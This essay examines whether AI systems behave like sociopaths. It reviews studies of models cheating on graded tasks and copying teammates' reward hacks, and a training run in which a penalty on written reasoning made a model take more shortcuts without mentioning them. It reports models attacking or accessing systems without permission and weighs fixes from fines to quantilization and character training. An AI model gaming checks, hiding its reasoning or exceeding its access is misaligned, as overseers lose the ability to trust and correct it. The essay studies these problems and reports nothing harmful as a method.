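A person answering a personality questionnaire reports, however inaccurately, on how they usually think and act. Tice and colleagues told each model that it was an artificial intelligence and had it choose an answer. A model trained only to predict text will choose the answer its training text makes most likely for such a character. If that text included many stories about ruthless machines, a high score may only reflect how those stories portray machines, so it doesn't show that the training made the model a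 psychopath.

Small changes in how a question is presented can also affect which answer a model chooses, so the researchers asked each question in eight formats. Some formats only changed the order of the answers or replaced the word "Answer" with "Response". A person who seemed callous when the callous option came first and kind when it came second would have no measurable level of callousness. Averaging over the formats gives a steadier score, but it doesn't show what the score measures.

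Psychologists trust a questionnaire partly because its scores predict how people behave elsewhere. In people, certain attitudes and habits tend to occur together, so someone who admits to enjoying revenge is also more likely to break rules. A model could reproduce that pattern in its answers because human writing contains it, yet behave differently itself. Anthropic's cheating model behaved well in conversation and badly as an agent, so a questionnaire, which is more like a conversation than agent work, could easily have missed the problem. Researchers could check whether the scores predict a model's behavior by giving the test to Gray Swan's 20 models and seeing whether those with high psychopathy scores also cheat more.

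### Whether the behaviour is a trait

People don't behave very consistently either. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and found that a child's honesty in one situation poorly predicted their honesty in another. Psychologists usually reply that traits show up in averages over many occasions. A model therefore needn't be callous every time to count as callous, but its conduct shouldn't depend mostly on the details of the situation.

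Instructions make a large difference to how often AI models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity puzzles and found that all but one cheated. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating would count as a failure. Sensitivity to penalties explains this drop much better than a fixed indifference to rules does. Under those instructions, eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the stricter instructions. Some also stopped searching the web for answers and started probing the test's own systems, as an agent might if it cared about passing and not about the rule.

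Seeing other agents cheat may matter even more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents, using six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% copied it, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat.

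Vaid also gave agents a new problem without showing them what teammates had done on it. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheating. The habit carried over to a new task, as a trait would, but a single example had been enough to create it. Someone who starts stealing as soon as a colleague gets away with it has a stable trait, but it is closer to suggestibility than to callousness.

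A model's ranking can also change with the type of test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra attacked systems it had no permission to touch more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Gray Swan tested a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and found less cheating than in any other model. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or the two tests may measure different things, since a model could follow the rules carefully in office tasks but still be reckless about hacking. Højmark and colleagues similarly describe reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, because a model may pay attention to graders when it writes code and ignore them in ordinary conversation.

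On this evidence, some models have a fairly stable disposition to cheat on automatically scored tasks, at least until their developers release a new version. That is a trait in a narrow sense, but "sociopathic" implies a broader one: that the same model would also disregard a patient, a tenant or a stranger who had no way to complain. Anthropic's experiment shows that training can produce misconduct that spreads in roughly this way, but also that the spread depends on how the training presents the cheating. To show that a commercial model has the broader trait, researchers would have to give it many different opportunities to gain by hurting someone, with no visible grader, and find that it took most of them.

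## What follows for designing systems driven by a metric

When a model cheats, its developers often start by penalizing the cheating, much as governments fine factories for polluting. In the factory example, a fine of about six cents for each dollar of harm was enough to make an indifferent manager switch from process A to the much cleaner process B, but that calculation assumed that inspectors could see all the harm.

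### Penalties and the gauge

Suppose the inspectors read a gauge in the factory chimney, and the manager can pay 0.5 a day to send the smoke around it. Diverting the smoke doesn't change how much the neighbours breathe. The manager can still run only A, B or C, and pays a fine of *f* for each unit of harm the gauge records.

| Choice | Measured harm | True harm | Profit after the fine | Profit before the fine, minus true harm |
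|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 10 − 20*f* | −10 |
| A with hiding | 0 | 20 | 9.5 | −10.5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 9 − 3*f* | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Once *f* exceeds 1/40, hiding the smoke from A costs less than paying the fine on it. No fine can make the manager choose B, because B earns at most 9 and A with hiding earns 9.5 whatever the fine. A manager who gives true harm full weight still runs B, and would never hide smoke, because hiding it costs money and doesn't reduce the harm to the neighbours.

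The government could make hiding more expensive by penalising it separately. If *f* is 0.1 and inspectors discover one case of hiding in ten, any penalty above 8 makes B the most profitable choice. Raising the fine on smoke instead would make the problem worse. B beats A with hiding only if hiding costs more than 1 + 3*f*, and this threshold rises with the fine because a manager who honestly runs B has to pay it too. The inspectors could also put gauges in the neighbours' gardens, which would detect the smoke even if the manager sent it around the chimney gauge.

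Volkswagen did much the same as this manager. In 2015 it admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly during them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar effect in training an AI model. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In one small training run, which was not part of any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that usually indicate cheating became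 26% more common.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the mentions would have thought the penalty was working.

Training reinforces whatever scores well, and an attempt that took a shortcut without mentioning it escaped the penalty, so the model need not have planned to deceive anyone. In a comparable run, after Google stopped the grader from seeing the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although it comes from only two small runs.

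*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Without a penalty, the reasoning remains a reliable guide to what the models are doing, and developers who see a shortcut in it can still repair the task that rewarded it. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own accidental mistakes to a confidential scheme usually avoid a penalty.

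Stronger threats have the same weakness. Crable points out in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that threatening to shut down an AI system for violating moral principles might only encourage it to avoid detection. With a large robot or a self-driving car, someone might also have to reach the off switch in person, and could get there too late.

### Rules that no gain can outweigh

A decision-maker under a constraint, such as the earlier limit of 5 on the factory's harm, picks the highest-scoring action that the constraint allows. The manager runs B if the limit applies to true harm. If it applies to measured harm, the manager runs A and hides the harm, because the gauge then reads zero and A with hiding scores 9.5, compared with 9 for B. A constraint is therefore no better than a fine at dealing with harm that nobody measures.

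One way around this is to forbid particular acts instead of results. An inspector who can't estimate how much asthma the smoke causes may still be able to see a pipe that bypasses the gauge. Developers can go further and make some acts impossible. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from Google DeepMind's safety team, describes such a test, in which the model has to make a program run faster but can't edit the script that times it. The team still uses an automatic rater to look for other ways of cheating, so it evidently doesn't expect locking the script to be enough.

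Nobody can list every act to forbid. The psychologist Jonas Kaplan told Crable that a model flexible enough to do useful things its makers didn't anticipate can also do harmful things they didn't anticipate. Companies find gaps in the law for the same reason, as Rio Tinto did when it blasted the shelters at Juukan Gorge without breaking any rule.

Absolute rules are also awkward when the harm is only a risk. Any factory might explode, so a rule against taking any chance of killing someone would close them all. Suppose the rule instead allows each factory a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal explosion each year. If a thousand factories use the same software and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one such explosion in a year is about 63%. Whoever writes such a rule for an AI system therefore has to consider how many copies will follow it.

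### Stopping short of the maximum

The most extreme plans often score highest for the wrong reasons, so some researchers have looked for ways to make a system search less hard. Jessica Taylor proposed a method called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designers start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people would ordinarily take. The system ranks these actions by its objective, then picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top tenth, instead of the best one.

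Suppose 1,000 ordinary managers each write a plan for the factory. The most profitable plan does 1,000 units of harm that the objective ignores, and the other plans do no harm.

| How the system chooses | Chance of the harmful plan | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 plans | 0.1% | 1 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 10 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 100 |
| The most profitable plan | 100% | 1,000 |

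Choosing from the top tenth makes any plan at most ten times as likely as before, so it multiplies the average harm by at most ten. Taylor proved this in general. The limit holds even if the designers don't know what the harm is and can't measure it, which isn't true of a fine or a constraint on harm. Developers can get the same guarantee from a language model by asking it for ten answers and using the one with the highest score, since this also makes any answer at most ten times as likely.

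The guarantee applies to a single choice. If the factory picks a new plan from the top tenth every day, the chance that it has used the harmful plan at least once exceeds 50% after about 70 days. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games like this.

Quantilizers also depend on the plans they start with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. If half the industry's managers already run A, 40% run B and 10% run C, a system that chooses from the most profitable half will run A every time. The guarantee still holds, because the average harm rises from 11.2 to 20, which is less than double, but the neighbours gain nothing from it. A company that defends its conduct as standard industry practice relies on the same kind of starting point, where the harmful plan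 is already common.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tried the method on three simple simulations with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a robot that was supposed to hop forward earned points for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise its points leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer wanted to rule out. In all three, quantilizers based on human play did better than the maximiser at what the designer intended.

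However, imitating the human players worked slightly better still in two of the three tasks. A quantilizer choosing from the top 1% clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task. Carey also showed that the guarantee fails if the score can greatly understate how good an action is. In that case, either pure imitation or pure maximisation offers a better guarantee.

The biggest practical objection to weaker optimisation is that it makes a system less capable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects it as a safety measure because it sacrifices too much performance for the safety it adds, limiting a system's planning on every task, including the harmless ones. A system that chose among the things mathematicians usually try would probably not have found the strange new code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A company that settles for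 an adequate profit is at a similar disadvantage if its rivals don't. It may also be tempted to hire a contractor who maximises. MIRI raises the same worry about AI systems that aim only for a good enough result, though a quantilizer would rarely delegate to a maximiser if people rarely do.

The Google DeepMind researchers are more hopeful about limiting how far ahead a system learns to plan. They cite work by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues in which a model writes tests for a program and then the program itself. If training rewards the model whenever the program passes, the model can learn to write tests that are too easy. In the alternative, an overseer scores the tests when the model writes them, and nothing that happens later changes the score. Training then doesn't reward easy tests, as long as the overseer can recognise a good one.

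This is the opposite of the usual advice to companies, which is to look further ahead. A manager who does so may become more wary of lawsuits, but also has time to win over the inspectors.

Developers could also make very large gains less attractive to an AI system. The philosopher Will MacAskill, interviewed by Rob Wiblin, suggests training AI systems to be averse to risk. He imagines an AI with a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it valued every dollar equally, it would need at least $500 trillion to give up the attempt. If it instead valued each tenfold increase in its wealth equally, and failure would leave it with $1,000, it would prefer any guaranteed payment over $1 billion to the gamble. Such an AI would still be indifferent to the people it dealt with. It would also have to believe that they would pay, and MacAskill concedes that it might suspect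 the offer was only a test.

### Building concern into the goal

Another approach is to give the system a goal that includes other people's welfare. In 2023 the neuroscientist Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues argued in *Science Robotics* that engineers had been building only half of empathy, the ability to recognise a person's feelings and perform a suitable response. Human sociopaths can often do this too. The researchers thought AI systems also needed an equivalent of the emotional half, and that this required making the systems vulnerable.

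One of these researchers, Antonio Damasio, described a version of the idea in 2019 with Kingson Man. A machine would treat certain internal variables as its health and try to keep them in balance. According to Crable, good actions would help steady the variables and undesired actions would upset them. But if the designers decide which actions upset the balance, the machine has to detect those actions, and the disturbance becomes another penalty that depends on a measurement.

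A later experiment avoids that problem by connecting one agent's health directly to another's. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, based their set-up on studies of capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. Two simulated agents have either high or low energy, and each loses energy at random. Only one can reach the food, and at every step it either eats or passes food to its partner. The simulation ends early if either agent goes hungry for ten steps in a row. The agent with the food learns by trial and error, and its reward is the fall in its own "drive", a number that is high when it is hungry.

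Yoshida and Man compared four versions of this agent:

| What the agent with the food has | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| Only its own drive | Rarely shared |
| A view of its partner's energy | Rarely shared |
| Half its partner's drive added to its own | Shared often, even when its partner wasn't hungry |
| Both the view and the added drive | Shared mostly when its partner was hungry |

The second agent had exact information about when its partner was starving and did nothing, so it is a fair model of what people mean by a sociopath. The first agent was as vulnerable as the others, which suggests that vulnerability alone makes a machine look after only itself. The sharing came from the added drive, which is the same as the manager's weight *w*, here set at 0.5. An agent with that weight feeds itself first and its partner next, without having to feel anything.

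Giving an agent this weight is easy in a simulation, where the agent can be given its partner's true energy. In the real world, a machine has to infer how people are. Yoshida and Man partly addressed this by having each agent show an outward expression of its energy. An agent learned to read its own expressions and then read its partner's in the same way, and sharing still emerged. This worked because both agents produced expressions by the same rule. It may not work between machines and people, because a machine's states, such as a low battery, have little in common with a person's, such as grief.

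Reading expressions also brings back the problem of the gauge, because a machine designed to stop the signs of distress could suppress them without relieving the distress. Yoshida and Man's agents had no way to do this, but a capable system in a hospital or care home might, for example by sedating people who complain.

Steven Byrnes discusses this kind of failure in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where he writes that the way to make goal-directed systems non-ruthless is "not obvious, indeed not even known". He would be happy in principle for a ruthless planner to run the world if its goal were an excellent future for everyone, but somebody would have to define that goal without leaving a loophole. Adding half of another agent's hunger to a formula shows that concern can be part of a goal, but not how to specify what matters to a person.

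There may be no single correct formula. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* draws on ethicists' proofs that certain plausible requirements for judging a population's welfare contradict one another. Eckersley argues that powerful AI systems should therefore not have a utility function (another name for an objective function). Designers might instead let a system remain uncertain about its goal. If the factory's software treated every weight on harm between 0.5 and 1 as reasonable, it could run B without asking anyone, since B is best at all of those weights. If the range were 1 to 2, C would be best at some weights, and the software could refer the decision to a person.

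Concern for others can be built into companies too. A town might require the factory to draw its drinking water from just downstream of its waste pipe, so that its staff share the neighbours' risk. This gives managers a reason to limit pollution in that stretch of river, unless they drink bottled water, but no reason to limit smoke. Tying executives' bonuses to accident rates has a more familiar weakness, because it is easier to leave accidents unreported than to prevent them.

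### Training a character

If nobody can write a good enough goal, developers might try to train judgement instead. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that describes the character it hopes they will have. The constitution mostly favours good values and judgement over strict rules, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could kill many people. Anthropic's *Alignment* similarly describes the work as trying to implement an ideal persona.

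One of Anthropic's reasons is that a narrow rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. Suppose developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone is upset, even when that isn't what the person needs. The model might learn that it is the kind of thing that protects itself first, and behave that way elsewhere. This is a reasonable worry because, in an earlier Anthropic experiment, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research.

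Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews made a comparable case for companies in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1982. They objected to trusting markets to turn self-interest to good use, and to relying on governments to impose morality from outside, because neither approach left a role for a company's own moral judgement. They thought a company could have a conscience in the sense that matters. This required two qualities of a responsible person: rationality, including care in working out the alternatives and their consequences, and respect for people as more than instruments. Managers would have to build both into how the company made decisions.

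A conscience of this kind could deal with the hidden smoke better than a fine, because a manager who respects the neighbours has no reason to want a false reading. But it gives whoever has it a lot of discretion, and Bakan's complaint that nobody elected the executives applies too. Wiblin raises a similar worry about AI, that many people would find it creepy if a model weighed their requests against its own plan to improve them. MacAskill's answer is to give models widely shared concerns, such as the effects on others, without having them promote a particular moral view.

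A conscience must also survive pressure to produce results. Suppose a model is honest in 90% of its attempts, and its developers then train it only on results. Honest attempts earn 0.5 points on average and dishonest ones earn 0.6. If each kind's share grows in proportion to its score, as in the earlier example of the curt refund bot, the honest share will fall to 59% after ten rounds and 19% after twenty. The developers could make one task in ten reward honesty, but on those tasks an honest attempt would have to earn 0.9 points more than a dishonest one to offset the 0.1-point gap on the rest. Even this would fail if the model could tell the two kinds of task apart.

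The most encouraging evidence comes from an OpenAI paper, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added a small share of realistic conversations to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning to test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. Some conversations required the model to admit uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion. On 44 of 53 other evaluations, which included tests for deception and reward hacking, the model did better than one trained with the same computing power but without these conversations.

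Training on good conduct in health conversations alone also improved the model's behavior in tests unrelated to health. Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the effect by training the model to give bad medical advice. Its medical answers got worse, though somewhat less than those of a comparison model, and its conduct in other areas held up far better. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the researchers could not tell how much of this resistance came from the traits and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

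This approach may be closer to Anthropic's than The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* suggests by calling it fundamentally different. A constitution can affect a model only through training, and OpenAI's method still gives the model a score, for honesty instead of sales. If the grader can't distinguish an honest answer from one that only sounds honest, the model may learn to give answers that only sound honest. The improvement on tests with different graders is some evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale.

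Some of the differences between Tice and colleagues' models also remained after further training on example answers and on choices between better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra stories of well-behaved AI systems chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the stories only in the last tenth of the first stage of training achieved most of the benefit. Average performance on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

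None of these experiments is quite the test needed for the honesty example. Tice and colleagues did not go on to train their models for results, and OpenAI's team rewarded the good traits alongside other goals instead of ending those rewards and then applying pressure. A direct test would train a character first, then reward only success for a long time, and measure the character at every stage. Apollo Research's framework could then help explain any change.

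Commercial models provide a rougher test, since developers train them for both character and results. Claude models cheat less than many of their rivals, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and a setup mistake had given them internet access. Anthropic blamed its own security practices, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and their "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Character training had not removed the fault that critics find in companies, though nobody knows how the same models would have behaved without that training.

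### Who chose the metric

The word "sociopathic" has been useful to some engineers. Christov-Moore and colleagues used it to identify a missing part. The agent that watched its partner starve shows that they were right to distinguish knowing about distress from acting on it. Someone concerned only with accuracy might have given that agent a better view of its partner, but this would not have changed its behavior.

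But the word "sociopathic" can also direct attention to the wrong place. Crable imagines a program for scheduling surgery that might "spontaneously" favour patients whose insurance pays more over sicker patients. If the hospital scored the program on revenue, this behaviour would not be spontaneous, because the program would be doing what the hospital had rewarded. Calling it a sociopath would blame the program for a management decision. If the hospital had instead scored the program on medical need, and it still favoured better-insured patients, the fault would more likely lie in its earlier training, and the developer would have to explain it.

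Investigators can often tell these cases apart by changing the metric. If the program treats patients fairly once the hospital stops scoring it on revenue, the hospital's choice of metric was probably the main cause. If it keeps favouring the same patients, retraining or replacing it makes more sense. Either way, some person or company is responsible. A company can sometimes deserve blame for its own structure because it could have changed that structure, but an AI system doesn't choose its reward function.

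As with the factory's owner, how much blame the designers deserve depends on what they knew. Google penalised its model's reasoning by accident and published what happened, so a developer who did the same thing today would have had fair warning. A regulator who fines factories based on a smoke gauge is negligent if they keep the rule unchanged after a factory hides its smoke, but only naive before that.

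Designers take on more responsibility when they train a model to have a character. MacAskill compares a wholly obedient AI to a hammer, which will hit a nail or someone's head as its owner wishes. Most of the responsibility for how such a tool is used falls on the user. Developers who train a model to refuse requests or raise other people's interests share responsibility for what it refuses and what it allows. MacAskill told Wiblin that a handful of companies currently make these choices for systems that may one day do most of the world's work. If one of those systems ranks patients by what they can pay, both the people who trained it and the hospital that scored it should have to explain why.
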